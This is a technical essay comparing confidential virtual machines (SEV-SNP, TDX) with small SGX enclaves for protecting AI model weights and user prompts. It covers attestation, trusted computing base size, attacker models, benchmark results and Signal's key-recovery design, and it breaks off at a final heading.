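# Confidential Virtual Machines and Small Enclaves: The Attack Surface Added by the Guest Operating System

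## Trusted code, attack surface and the two ways to draw the boundary

Confidential computing protects data while a computer works on it, even from the computer's owner. Encryption already protects data in storage and data crossing a network, but a program must decrypt data to compute on it. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the machine can copy the decrypted data out of memory. When a company runs an AI model on rented servers, that data includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the text users send.

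The hardware puts a boundary between some of the software and the rest of the machine. Designers can draw that boundary around an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, or around one small program. Code inside the boundary may be able to access the secrets, so users must trust much more code when it encloses a whole virtual machine. How much this matters depends on who is attacking and what they can access.

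### Host, guest and protected area

A cloud server usually runs several customers' workloads at once, each in a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer. The hypervisor is the program that creates virtual machines and divides processor time and memory among them. The hypervisor and the rest of the server's own software make up the host. The guest is everything inside one virtual machine: the firmware that starts it, the kernel, the background services and the applications. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory and devices. Programs use system calls to access files or the network through the kernel.

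Normally the host has total control over the guest. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what a hostile hypervisor can do: read and write any host memory, change the tables that map the guest's memory to physical memory, inject interrupts, pause or copy the guest, and control the devices it presents to the guest.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes most of that power away. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, alter that data or alter the code. These parties can include the host's operating system, its administrators and the owner of the hardware. The Consortium's stated goal is to make such access no longer "economically or logically viable" as an attack, which falls short of making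 it impossible. A TEE also does not keep the service running, since the host can always switch the machine off.

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole guest. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are the main server versions. An enclave, in the narrower sense used below, holds one program or part of one without a general-purpose operating system, and Intel's SGX is the main server version. Enclaves came first, and *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates the shift towards whole virtual machines to around 2019. Usage varies between papers. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) applies "enclave" to any application that a TEE protects, CVMs included.

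### Measurement and attestation

Protecting a program is of little use if it is the wrong program. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration it loads. Any change to the code changes the hash. In attestation, a remote party obtains and checks a signed statement of these measurements.

In the Confidential Computing Consortium's example, the remote party opens a secure channel and sends a challenge. The machine passes the challenge to its trusted hardware, which gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge. The remote party verifies the signature and compares the measurements with known good values. It also checks that the signed evidence contains its challenge, so that no one can replay an old report. It sends secrets only after these checks pass.

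The hash identifies the code but does not show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior." The hardware will also sign for an image that contains a backdoor, and a kernel with a known flaw stays exploitable inside a CVM.

The hardware's own measurement also omits memory pages added after startup, which do not appear in the report, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). Designers respond with a chain in which each stage checks the next before running it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes one in production. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and uses it to check that file system, and software in the main file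 system checks the application. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch, it found several vulnerabilities that broke the privacy model, all of which Meta patched. The firm concluded in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability".

### What must be right, and what an attacker can reach

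The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the secrets to stay safe. ANSSI divides it into the manufacturer's part, which is the processor and its firmware, and the user-provided part, which is everything running inside the protected area. Cloud providers often insert their own components there too. The choice between a CVM and an enclave is mostly about the size of the user-provided part.

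People often measure a TCB in lines of source code. Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, accept that any line can hold a flaw but find the count imprecise. Much of the Linux source is never compiled for a given machine, some modules never load, and an attacker can't reach some functions. They want to measure the attack surface instead. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

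Kurmus and colleagues define the attack surface precisely, using a graph with an arrow from each function in a program to every function it calls. The entry functions, E, are those the attacker can call directly. The barrier functions, X, are those that stop the attacker going further, such as a check for administrator rights. The attack surface is every function that some path of calls from E can reach without passing through X. They measure its size by giving each function a weight, such as its number of lines of code, and adding up the weights of the functions in the attack surface.

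Both E and X depend on the attacker, so one kernel has several attack surfaces. Kurmus and colleagues compare the surfaces for two attackers. The first can interact with all the hardware and partly controls a privileged program, so the surface is the whole running kernel plus any module it might load, which is close to the usual notion of the TCB. The second controls one unprivileged program and can only make system calls, so the surface is only the kernel code those calls can reach.

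A CVM nearly always has a larger TCB than an enclave, but whether it is easier to attack depends on which attacker is assumed.

### Four attackers

**A hostile host** controls everything outside the TEE. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, explains that this attacker is awkward for a guest kernel because kernel developers have traditionally trusted the hardware and firmware underneath. They worried about programs running on top of the kernel and outsiders attacking through a network, a USB port or a tampered disk. In a CVM, the threat also comes from the host, which controls the guest's communication with most of its hardware. The document does not presume that the host is malicious, but the host's software is large, and a guest benefits from not having to trust it.

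For this attacker, Reshetova and Bilbao define the attack surface as any interface that the guest kernel exposes to the host and that the CVM technology does not itself protect. They include device communication channels, direct memory access, device configuration data, requests to the hypervisor, memory pages shared with the host, interrupts that the host may inject, and side channels. The host also typically supplies the firmware, kernel image and kernel command line at startup, and the guest's owner should distrust all of them until attestation has established what they are.

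Their threat matrix then lists what a misbehaving host might try. It can tamper with the boot files or settings. It can read, alter or replay data on its way to a disk or network card. It can send malformed input that kernel code may mishandle, giving the host control. It can also send well-formed but harmful input, such as a false time or predictable "random" numbers, which format checks would not catch. Denial of service is out of scope. They deliberately left mitigations out of the matrix, which also gives no estimate of how much kernel code sits behind each interface.

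**A remote user** attacks by sending requests that the service must process. This attacker has no other access to the machine and looks like any other customer. Meta (2025) says of its own system that there is potentially an attack surface "anywhere the system processes untrusted data". One CVM usually serves many people at once, so a user who takes over a service inside it may be able to read other people's messages.

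**An operator with legitimate access** administers the guest by logging in, changing settings, reading logs and running diagnostics. Memory encryption doesn't protect against this operator, who uses interfaces that the guest's designers built. Meta removed the most obvious of these by prohibiting remote shell access to the CVM, and it filters the logs that leave.

**A supplier of code in the image** wrote or built something that runs inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the base image, the language interpreter and precompiled libraries as examples. It also lists the build environment, where an intruder could insert code into the finished image. A supplier's code already runs inside, so the supplier needs no interface to attack through. For this attacker, the attack surface is about the same as the user-provided TCB, and lines of code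 are a fairer measure of it than they are for the other attackers.

Who fills these roles depends on whose secret is being protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the model's owner, the data's owner and the provider of the computers do not trust one another. A customer might try to steal the weights, and the model's owner, who may also be the operator and supplier, might try to steal the customer's prompts.

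ANSSI lists two more adversaries, the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the server. Both attack the hardware that CVMs and enclaves depend on. A compromised guest operating system is better seen as a position that any of the four attackers might gain than as a separate adversary, which is how *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats it. A design that survives this compromise has an advantage against all four.

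### An example machine

One example is a CVM that serves an AI model on a rented server with one GPU. Its key exchange follows the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The host starts the CVM. Firmware loads the kernel, and the kernel opens an encrypted disk.
2. The CVM fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary cloud storage.
3. It creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public one to a key server inside a signed attestation report. The key server checks the report, encrypts the weights' key so that only this CVM can read it, and sends it back.
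4. The CVM decrypts the weights, and the GPU driver passes them over an encrypted link to the GPU.
5. Users' devices check the attestation for themselves and send encrypted prompts. The inference server, the program that runs the model, decrypts each prompt and returns an encrypted answer.

| Layer | Its job | Who can feed it input directly |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the virtual machine and loads the kernel | Host |
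| Kernel | Manages memory, devices and programs | Host, through devices and interrupts; remote user, through network traffic; any program in the guest, through system calls |
| GPU driver | Sets up the encrypted link and sends work to the GPU | Host, which carries the traffic |
| Disk encryption | Decrypts stored data | Host, which holds the disk |
| Management agent | Applies settings and reports on health | Operator; host, if it relays the commands |
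| Container runtime | Unpacks the application and starts it in a restricted space | Host or operator, whichever delivers the package |
| Inference server | Handles prompts and runs the model | Remote user |

A supplier may have written any row.

The example machine is hypothetical but realistic. Meta's confidential virtual machine runs on SEV-SNP with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and its guest contains a Linux kernel, an attestation agent, a diagnostics service and a container holding vLLM, a widely used inference server. Meta has removed more from its guest than the example assumes. It has replaced the network interfaces with a few controlled channels, and the system keeps no persistent storage.

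### The trade-off as Pattern Labs and Anthropic state it

The GPU makes the wide boundary attractive for AI, because weights and prompts must stay protected when they move from the processor to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider accelerators both with and without their own confidential mode. For those without one, one option is to treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE. The accelerator is then inside the boundary by definition and needs no special handling. But they write that this option "could introduce additional attack surface", meaning the operating system and the services running on it, which a leaner TEE could avoid.

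The paper offers this as design advice, qualified by "could" and unsupported by measurement, without specifying which attacker gains or by how much. Elsewhere the paper warns that a flaw in any backend software inside the protected area endangers that area, and it lists the Linux kernel, Docker, base images and core libraries such as PyTorch as examples. A smaller boundary excludes the Linux kernel, but it excludes PyTorch only if the designers can also keep the model-running code away from the decrypted data.

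Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a summary that accompanied the paper, sketches a design with a small trusted boundary. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the data and hands it to the accelerator, while most of the inference server stays outside the boundary and never receives plaintext. The design does not yet protect against a hostile host. Anthropic judged the means of sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator too immature, and for the time being would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre.

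### A simple model of the risk

Suppose an attacker can reach n components, and that a successful attack on any one of them exposes the secret. Let pᵢ be the chance that this attacker breaks component i within, say, a year. If the components fail independently, the chance that the attacker gets the secret is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The product is the probability that no component is compromised. With invented values of 1% for the management agent, 2% for the kernel and 5% for the inference server, P = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 7.8%.

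Removing the agent and the kernel brings this down to 5%, while making the inference server flawless and leaving the other two unchanged brings it down to about 3%. With these numbers, the operating system and its services are a real but smaller part of the risk. Swapping the values for the kernel and the inference server reverses that conclusion. Much of the disagreement over where to draw the boundary is in effect about these values, which differ for each of the four attackers.

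Independence is the weak assumption. Components share code, so one bad library or compromised build system can break many of them at once. They also share a kernel, even when they run in separate containers. Meta notes that a single kernel manages all of its containers. One kernel flaw can therefore break the isolation between all the containers on a machine. Attackers also differ in skill. If nine attackers in ten can break nothing and the tenth succeeds at rates of 10%, 20% and 50%, the averages are still 1%, 2% and 5%, but P falls to 6.4%. A defender who meets the tenth attacker loses 64% of the time.

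For three components with small values, the error is tolerable because P must lie between 5% (the largest single value) and 8% (the sum of all three), however the failures depend on one another. The error grows with the number of components. With ten components at 5% each, P is about 40% if they fail independently and 5% if all ten share a single flaw.

The other assumption, that one break is enough, is also sometimes wrong. If the management agent holds no secrets, an attacker who takes it over still needs a second flaw, probably in the kernel, to reach the weights. The chances of the two breaks are then multiplied, not added.

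Extra code does not always add risk. Kurmus and colleagues acknowledge that some functions shrink the attack surface, for instance by sanitizing input before passing it on. Disk encryption in the example machine is one such case. It enlarges the TCB and takes input directly from the host, but without it the host could read the disk.

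## The case for protecting the whole virtual machine

Supporters of confidential virtual machines (CVMs) accept that a CVM encloses more code than an enclave does. They usually compare a CVM with the ordinary virtual machine that most cloud customers already rent, which runs the same guest code but lets the provider's hypervisor read all of its memory. A CVM removes the host's access to that memory and requires few changes to the software.

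The market has largely moved toward CVMs. In *Confidential VMs Explained*, a comparison of SEV-SNP and TDX, Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) write that cloud users never widely adopted enclaves, partly because programs had to be redesigned to fit them. Several major cloud providers now rent out CVMs. According to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Intel dropped SGX from its processors for personal computers and kept it only in its Xeon server line. This is good evidence that CVMs are convenient, but little evidence of how secure they are.

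### How the hardware keeps the host out

SEV-SNP and TDX give similar protection but put the critical logic in different places. AMD uses the Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, which runs its own firmware and manages the keys. Intel uses the TDX module, software that runs on the main processor in a special mode. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* says the module "sits between the host and the guest".

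Both encrypt the guest's memory. On AMD's chips, the Secure Processor generates a random key for each CVM. Every memory access carries a tag identifying the guest that made it, and the memory controller uses the tag to choose the key, as Asad and colleagues explain. Data is readable inside the processor but encrypted in the memory chips, so a hypervisor that reads the guest's private memory gets ciphertext. Writing the same value twice to the same address used to produce the same ciphertext, so a host could learn about the data by watching for repeats. Newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the host.

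Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from moving a guest's pages around. The guest's own page tables first turn a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address. The nested page tables, which the hypervisor controls, then turn that into a real location in the server's memory. A hostile hypervisor could edit the nested tables to bring back an old copy of a page or make two guest addresses share one page, without decrypting anything.

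SEV-SNP counters this with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry records which guest owns the page, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. Asad and colleagues follow an attempted swap through the table:

1. The guest stores a secret at address A, which the nested tables map to physical page X. The entry for X shows this guest, address A and "accepted".
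2. The hypervisor assigns a different page, Y, to the guest at address A, and edits the nested tables so that A leads to Y. The instruction that assigns a page always clears the "accepted" mark.
3. The guest reads A. The processor sees that the guest never accepted Y and raises an exception.
4. The guest had already accepted a page at A, so it can tell that the host has switched pages, and it should shut down.

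The last step depends on the guest kernel. If the kernel simply accepted the new page, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at any time. TDX uses a separate, trusted set of nested tables for private memory and a table that assigns each physical page to at most one CVM. It also marks data written with a CVM's key. An unauthorised write clears the mark, and the guest stops when it next reads that data.

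Registers need protection too. A guest regularly pauses for the hypervisor to handle a request, and on an ordinary server the processor then saves the guest's registers where the hypervisor can read and change them. SEV-SNP encrypts the saved registers and blocks the hypervisor from writing to them. In TDX, the module saves and restores them. The guest passes the hypervisor only the values needed for the request. AMD added these defences in stages, partly in response to published attacks. The first version, SEV, encrypted only memory. SEV-ES added register encryption, and SEV-SNP added the page checks.

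At launch, the hypervisor hands over the guest's initial code and data, and the Secure Processor or the TDX module hashes each piece. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can add hashes of the kernel, its command line and the initial file system to the initial memory, so that the measurement also covers what loads afterwards. TDX provides extra measurement registers, which the firmware and kernel update as they load more components. TDX relies on a small SGX enclave for one of its most sensitive jobs, signing the measurements for a remote party. Intel wrote this enclave, which runs on the same host outside the CVM.

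Finally, the guest has to communicate with the outside world. Ordinary devices can't access its private memory, so the guest copies data through pages it marks as shared, called bounce buffers. The host can read and alter everything in these pages, so the guest must encrypt data before putting it there and check whatever comes back. The Linux kernel documentation tells developers to treat shared memory as completely untrusted. Newer AMD processors let suitable devices use private memory directly once their identity has been verified.

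### Running existing software

Once the firmware and kernel support these features, applications can run unmodified. SGX, by contrast, requires developers to split the program in two, identify every secret variable and keep it in the protected part. A mistake can leak secrets to the host. A library operating system removes most of this work. It is a small layer, linked to one application, that supplies the operating-system functions the application needs.

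In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the same language models in SGX, using the open-source library operating system Gramine, and in TDX, using an ordinary Linux guest. Gramine ran the models without significant changes to the code, but it does not fully implement every system call, and an incomplete one can be slow. They found TDX "considerably easier to work with", especially for complex workloads. They also ran a whole document-search pipeline inside TDX, including an Elasticsearch database, with a slowdown of 6–7%. But TDX users have to set up disk encryption themselves, whereas Gramine encrypts stored files automatically.

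*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes Targon, a commercial service that uses standard software to rent out AI servers belonging to anonymous owners. Each owner downloads an encrypted image of Ubuntu Linux with Nvidia's drivers already installed. When the image starts, a small agent obtains the disk key through attestation. The CVM then joins a cluster run by Kubernetes, a widely used system for scheduling containers, and must pass attestation again about every 72 minutes. Without protection for the whole virtual machine, the company would have had to adapt or replace Kubernetes, Ubuntu and the drivers.

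Patidar and colleagues work for Intel and for Manifold Labs, which runs the service, and their paper contains no performance measurements or attack tests. Their threat model also assumes a stronger attacker than the hardware's does. It gives the attacker full physical control of the server and assumes that TDX will still be secure, while the general CVM threat model in Misono and colleagues' study excludes physical attacks such as fault injection.

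### Removing the hypervisor from the trusted code

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor is the main barrier between one customer's virtual machine and another's. Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, wrote that almost all large cloud providers except Microsoft Azure relied on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. A flaw in KVM can therefore expose customers of many providers at once.

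The security firm Terra Security disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2026-99312, in November 2026. Its researchers read about 127 GB of the host server's memory from a virtual machine they controlled at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines.

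The flaw involves the nested page tables. Some hosts support nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run another virtual machine inside itself. When a reset signal stopped the inner machine, KVM failed to restore the pointer to the outer machine's nested tables, leaving it aimed at memory that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused that memory, the guest could fill it with its own entries, and the processor followed them to any physical page on the server. In a separate test on their own hardware, the researchers changed 32 bytes of the running host kernel.

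To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed root access in a guest on an AMD host with nested virtualization switched on. The Linux kernel team scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 and treated it as a risk to availability only. The 127 GB test is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's view. DigitalOcean confirmed the exploit on its own hosts and treated the flaw as critical.

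An SEV-SNP guest on the same server should have kept its private memory secret. The attacker's reads would not have carried the victim's tag, so the memory controller would not have applied the victim's key, and the attacker would have seen ciphertext at most. The attacker's writes should have failed, because the processor checks the Reverse Map Table even when the hypervisor writes to a guest's page. If the attacker had then taken over the host kernel, the CVM would have faced a hostile host, which its designers planned for.

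A CVM would not have protected everything. The attacker could still have read the pages the guest shares with the host, including any unencrypted data in them. Ordinary virtual machines and the host's own memory would have been as exposed as before. An attacker who controlled the host could also have shut the CVM down, sent malformed input to its kernel, or exploited a processor flaw such as those described in The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

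This was at least the fourth such flaw to become public in five months:

- In July, Kim (2026), in *Januscape*, reported a way for a guest to corrupt the host kernel's page tables on both Intel and AMD servers.
- In August, The Hacker News (2026) covered Zapscape, another of Kim's discoveries, which could run commands on the host with full privileges.
- In October came a flaw that let a guest read host memory in the live sandboxes of the hosting company Vercel, the subject of The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

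Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312 all depend on nested virtualization, which a provider can turn off. Many of the providers Terra surveyed had never enabled it on AMD servers. Turning it off is much easier than moving every customer to CVMs, but it doesn't protect customers from the provider's own staff, and customers have to trust that the provider has done it. With a CVM, they can check the attestation report.

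### The guest kernel as an asset

Supporters also count the guest's operating system as a benefit. The Linux kernel keeps programs out of one another's memory, so a break-in at one service does not immediately expose the rest. It has drivers for a wide range of hardware, and many people look for and fix its flaws. An enclave developer must find substitutes for these or do without them. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* notes that some TEE designs can't run multi-process programs or give programs access to dedicated hardware.

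CVE-2026-99312 partly supports the point about patches. The flaw was in the host's copy of Linux, but the guest's copy comes from the same project. The KVM maintainers heard about the flaw on October 21 and merged a fix on November 2. A small team with its own enclave software might struggle to fix a flaw that quickly. But the researchers traced the flaw to a 2022 security patch that fixed a different problem in nested virtualization. The flaw went unnoticed for almost four years in some of the most closely studied code in the world.

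The kernel's maturity also offers less protection against a hostile host. Misono and colleagues cite several studies that found drivers that don't check input from devices, and in a CVM that input comes from the host. Kernel developers are adding the checks, but the kernel is so complex that this takes a lot of manual analysis, and the changes are hard to get accepted.

### Measured costs

Misono and colleagues compared CVMs with ordinary virtual machines on the same hardware, using a recent AMD server for SEV-SNP and a recent Intel server for TDX. They ran the BERT language model on the processor, without a GPU.

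| Test | SEV-SNP slowdown | TDX slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a guest with 64 GB of memory | 102% or 231%, depending on the kernel version | 394% |
| Allocating 32 GB for the first time | 59% | 92% |
| Memory benchmarks, average | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| BERT, largest guest | 16% | 18% |
| BERT, largest guest, with idle polling | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Nginx web server, encrypted traffic | 10% | 31% |
| Nginx web server, encrypted traffic, with idle polling | 4% | 10% |
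| Network transfer (TCP) at full load | 21% | 60% |

The first two overheads matter little for a server that runs for weeks. The TDX guest took about 16 seconds to start instead of 3, and once it had accepted its memory, later allocations ran within 5% of normal speed.

Memory encryption and page checks reduce performance by a few per cent. Most of the larger slowdowns come from switching between guest and host. An idle virtual processor hands control to the hypervisor and has to switch back when work arrives. Operations that involve such a switch took on average 240% longer on SEV-SNP and 472% longer on TDX. The BERT test on TDX called the host about 99,000 times a second. Idle polling avoids many of these switches by keeping the virtual processor busy while it waits, but this uses the physical processor all the time.

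Copying through bounce buffers explains most of the network result. When Misono and colleagues made an ordinary Intel virtual machine use bounce buffers too, it lost 57% of its network speed, almost as much as the CVM. The Intel server started from a much higher speed, and its CVM still moved about 120 gigabits a second, against 72 on the AMD server, so the percentages don't show that AMD's design is faster.

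These results complicate a common argument for CVMs, that programs that use a lot of memory run better when they rarely cross the boundary. Crossings in SGX are indeed slow, because each one saves the enclave's state and clears the processor's caches. The first version of SGX also had only about 128 MB of protected memory for all the enclaves on a machine, while a language model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs about 14 GB. Intel has since made SGX's memory far more flexible.

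Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, on Intel processors without a GPU. On a server with current SGX, the enclave was slightly faster than a TDX virtual machine. With one processor, SGX slowed inference by 4.8–6.2% compared with running directly on the machine, and TDX slowed it by 5.5–10.7%. Inference is mostly arithmetic on data already in memory, so the program seldom needs to leave the enclave. Part of TDX's slowdown comes from virtualization itself, which slowed an ordinary virtual machine by 1.8–5.4%. For customers who already rent virtual machines, the additional slowdown from TDX was 3.0–7.0%.

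When the work was spread over two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24%, and SGX's reached as much as 230%. Each processor in such a server has its own nearby memory and takes longer to reach the other's. Neither technology's drivers handled this properly, but SGX presented all the memory as one block, so a program could end up with all its data beside one processor. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, did not fit in one processor's memory, and even TDX ran it too slowly to meet the target of 200 milliseconds per word, roughly human reading speed.

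CVMs therefore have an advantage for large models on CPUs, but it comes from how the drivers place memory, and better drivers could narrow it. Large commercial models usually run on GPUs, where the question of where to draw the protection boundary is different. With an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode, Chrapek and colleagues measured a performance loss of 4–8%, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation software added no overhead to inference in a TDX guest with the newer H200.

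### Whether a CVM reduces the trusted computing base

Supporters often say that a CVM reduces the TCB, which is true compared with an ordinary virtual machine. Let G be the guest's code, H the host's software and S the extra security firmware that a CVM needs. Excluding the hardware common to both, the TCB is G + H for an ordinary virtual machine and G + S for a CVM, so the CVM's TCB is smaller whenever S is smaller than H.

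Misono and colleagues counted about 2.3 million lines of code in a general-purpose Linux kernel built for an SEV-SNP guest, and another 0.2 million in the guest's startup firmware. AMD's security firmware had about 29,000 lines, and Intel's TDX module had 45,000. The host in these tests also ran Linux. If its kernel was about as large as the guest's, a rough estimate is that moving to SEV-SNP cuts the code that must be trusted from about 4.8 million lines to 2.5 million, excluding applications and services. The reduction is probably larger, since the host runs other software besides its kernel.

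The reduction helps against a hostile host, which can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory directly but must find a flaw to read a CVM's. It also helps against another customer who breaks out of a neighbouring virtual machine. It does little against a remote user, an operator or a supplier, because the guest operating system they can attack is unchanged.

CVMs and enclaves both exclude the host's software from the TCB, but a CVM's TCB is larger. Chrapek and colleagues note that, in their setups, TDX requires trusting the guest's whole operating system, while SGX with Gramine requires trusting only a minimal library operating system. Misono and colleagues, whose study is broadly favourable to CVMs, list the large TCB among their main findings and recommend shrinking it. Any inference software that handles decrypted data is part of the TCB in both designs, which narrows the relative difference.

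## The case for a small enclave, and how small enclaves stay

An enclave leaves the guest operating system out of the trusted code. Intel's SGX protects a range of memory inside one ordinary program. The kernel still starts that program, schedules it and reads its files, but it cannot read the protected range. Supporters want an enclave to hold so little code that people can check all of it. Most programs need operating system functions that such an enclave lacks, and developers who add them lose some of the benefit.

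### Building and measuring an enclave

The untrusted operating system builds the enclave, using instructions that Intel added to the processor:

1. ECREATE sets up a protected page that records the enclave's size and starting address.
2. EADD adds a 4-kilobyte page of code or data and sets whether the program may read, write or execute it. Some pages are thread control structures, and each thread needs a free one to enter the enclave.
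3. EEXTEND adds the page's contents to a running hash.
4. EINIT completes the hash and compares it with the value in a structure that the developer signed. The enclave can run only if they match.

The hash covers the enclave's layout as well as its contents. According to *MAGE* (2020), ECREATE adds the enclave's size to the hash, and each EADD adds the page's offset from the enclave's start. The hash also includes each page's type and permissions. It would therefore change if the operating system swapped two pages or made a data page executable. The same code and configuration produce the same hash on every machine, according to *S-FaaS* (2018).

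SGX attests to an enclave with a signed statement containing the enclave's hash, its signer's identity and a little data from the enclave, such as the hash of a new public key for receiving secrets. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) explains that, in the original design, EINIT also needed a token from a launch enclave signed with a key that Intel controlled. Intel could therefore decide which enclaves ran.

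### Crossing the boundary

The surrounding program enters the enclave with the EENTER instruction, which jumps to a predefined address, so the host can't start the code halfway through a function, where it might skip a check. The developer lists the permitted calls into the enclave (ECALLs) and out of it (OCALLs) in an interface file. Intel's development kit supplies code on both sides to route these calls, as *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) describes.

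Code inside an enclave can't make system calls directly. To read a file, it has to go through the surrounding program:

1. The enclave's runtime library saves the program's state in protected memory and copies the request to ordinary memory.
2. The EEXIT instruction leaves the enclave, and the surrounding program makes the system call.
3. The kernel puts the data in ordinary memory and returns a result.
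4. The surrounding program enters the enclave again. The runtime restores the saved state, and the enclave's code must check the result before using it.

Pointers, which are memory addresses passed as values, need particular care. Enclave code can access the surrounding program's memory as well as its own. If the host supplies a pointer that leads into the enclave, the code may overwrite its own secrets or copy them out. Suppose the enclave occupies S bytes starting at address B, and the host offers a buffer of n bytes at address p. The buffer lies wholly outside the enclave only if

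p + n ≤ B or p ≥ B + S

The code must also check that p + n has not wrapped past the largest possible address to a small number. It should then copy the data into the enclave before examining it, because another thread on the host could change the original between the check and the use.

Developers often miss such checks. *TeeRex* (2020) presents a tool that finds memory-corruption flaws in enclaves by working out which inputs would trigger them. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists four more tools that look for errors at the enclave boundary. A small enclave has fewer places for these errors, but a single error can expose everything inside.

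### Account recovery at Signal

Signal, an encrypted messaging service, runs one of the best-documented small enclaves. It lets people who lose their phones recover their keys with a short PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone with unlimited guesses would soon find it. Signal therefore needs a server that limits guesses and that its own staff cannot tamper with. According to *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020), the enclave's first version stored a random secret and a hash of the PIN for each user, and released the secret when it received a matching hash.

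The third version splits the job among three groups of servers. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes one group using SGX on Microsoft's cloud, one using SEV-SNP on Google's and one using Amazon's Nitro. Each group holds a different key for each user and uses it to compute a function of the PIN without seeing the PIN. The phone combines the results to recover the secret. Each group deletes its key for a user after u computations.

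In general, if there are n groups and recovery needs results from t + 1 of them, the groups can perform at most nu computations between them. Each guess uses t + 1, so the number of guesses is at most

⌊nu / (t + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal uses n = 3 and t = 2, which gives u guesses.

This system runs about 8,800 lines of C++ inside the enclave and another 5,300 lines of Go outside it to handle connections, administration and monitoring. A few people can read 8,800 lines closely, and the security firm NCC Group audited the system's predecessor. Connell and colleagues also proved that the protocol for keeping the servers' records synchronized stays safe if an attacker restores old memory on a limited number of servers. The proof covers a formal model of the protocol, so an error in the 1,541 lines of C++ that implement the protocol could still break the system.

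Because the enclave does one job, its measurement stands for one known behaviour. Signal's app contains the measurements it accepts and drops the connection if a server presents any other. A CVM's measurement can also cover a kernel and many services, so a patch to any of them may change it. Profian's *Enarx and Confidential VMs Compared* (2022) calls managing such images a "logistical nightmare". Profian sold a competing product, but Signal's experience partly supports the complaint. Signal's servers share data only with servers that have the same measurement, so users' phones have to move the secrets to each new version. A new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach everyone, and Signal runs the old and new servers side by side during that time. Doing this for every kernel patch would be very difficult.

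An enclave still depends on updates to the processor and its firmware. *SGX.fail* studied how six motherboard vendors responded to six prominent SGX flaws and found that updates took about 52 days after a flaw's publication to cover half of the vendors' products. Large cloud providers may update faster. Some of these updates require Signal to replace every server in a group one at a time, because the data exists only in memory and a restart would erase it.

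Against the four attackers, the small enclave compares well with a CVM:

- **A hostile host** has no guest kernel to attack and must find a flaw in the short program, its runtime or the processor.
- **A remote user** can send requests only to that program. But if the program has a flaw, there is no separate kernel inside to contain the damage.
- **An operator** has no login or management agent inside the enclave, unless the developer adds one.
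- **A supplier** has fewer components in which to hide harmful code.

Signal did not think this was enough to justify relying on SGX alone. Connell and colleagues note that attackers have extracted secrets from secure hardware before, and their design splits each secret so that it survives the failure of any two groups. One of those groups runs in CVMs, so Signal accepts a larger TCB there in exchange for different hardware.

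The CVMs were also faster. In tests on small servers costing about $140 a month per protected instance, the SEV-SNP group handled about 3,300 recovery requests a second, while the SGX group handled about 1,000. The servers were in different clouds, so the enclave boundary may explain only part of the difference.

### RAND's rule for code near model weights

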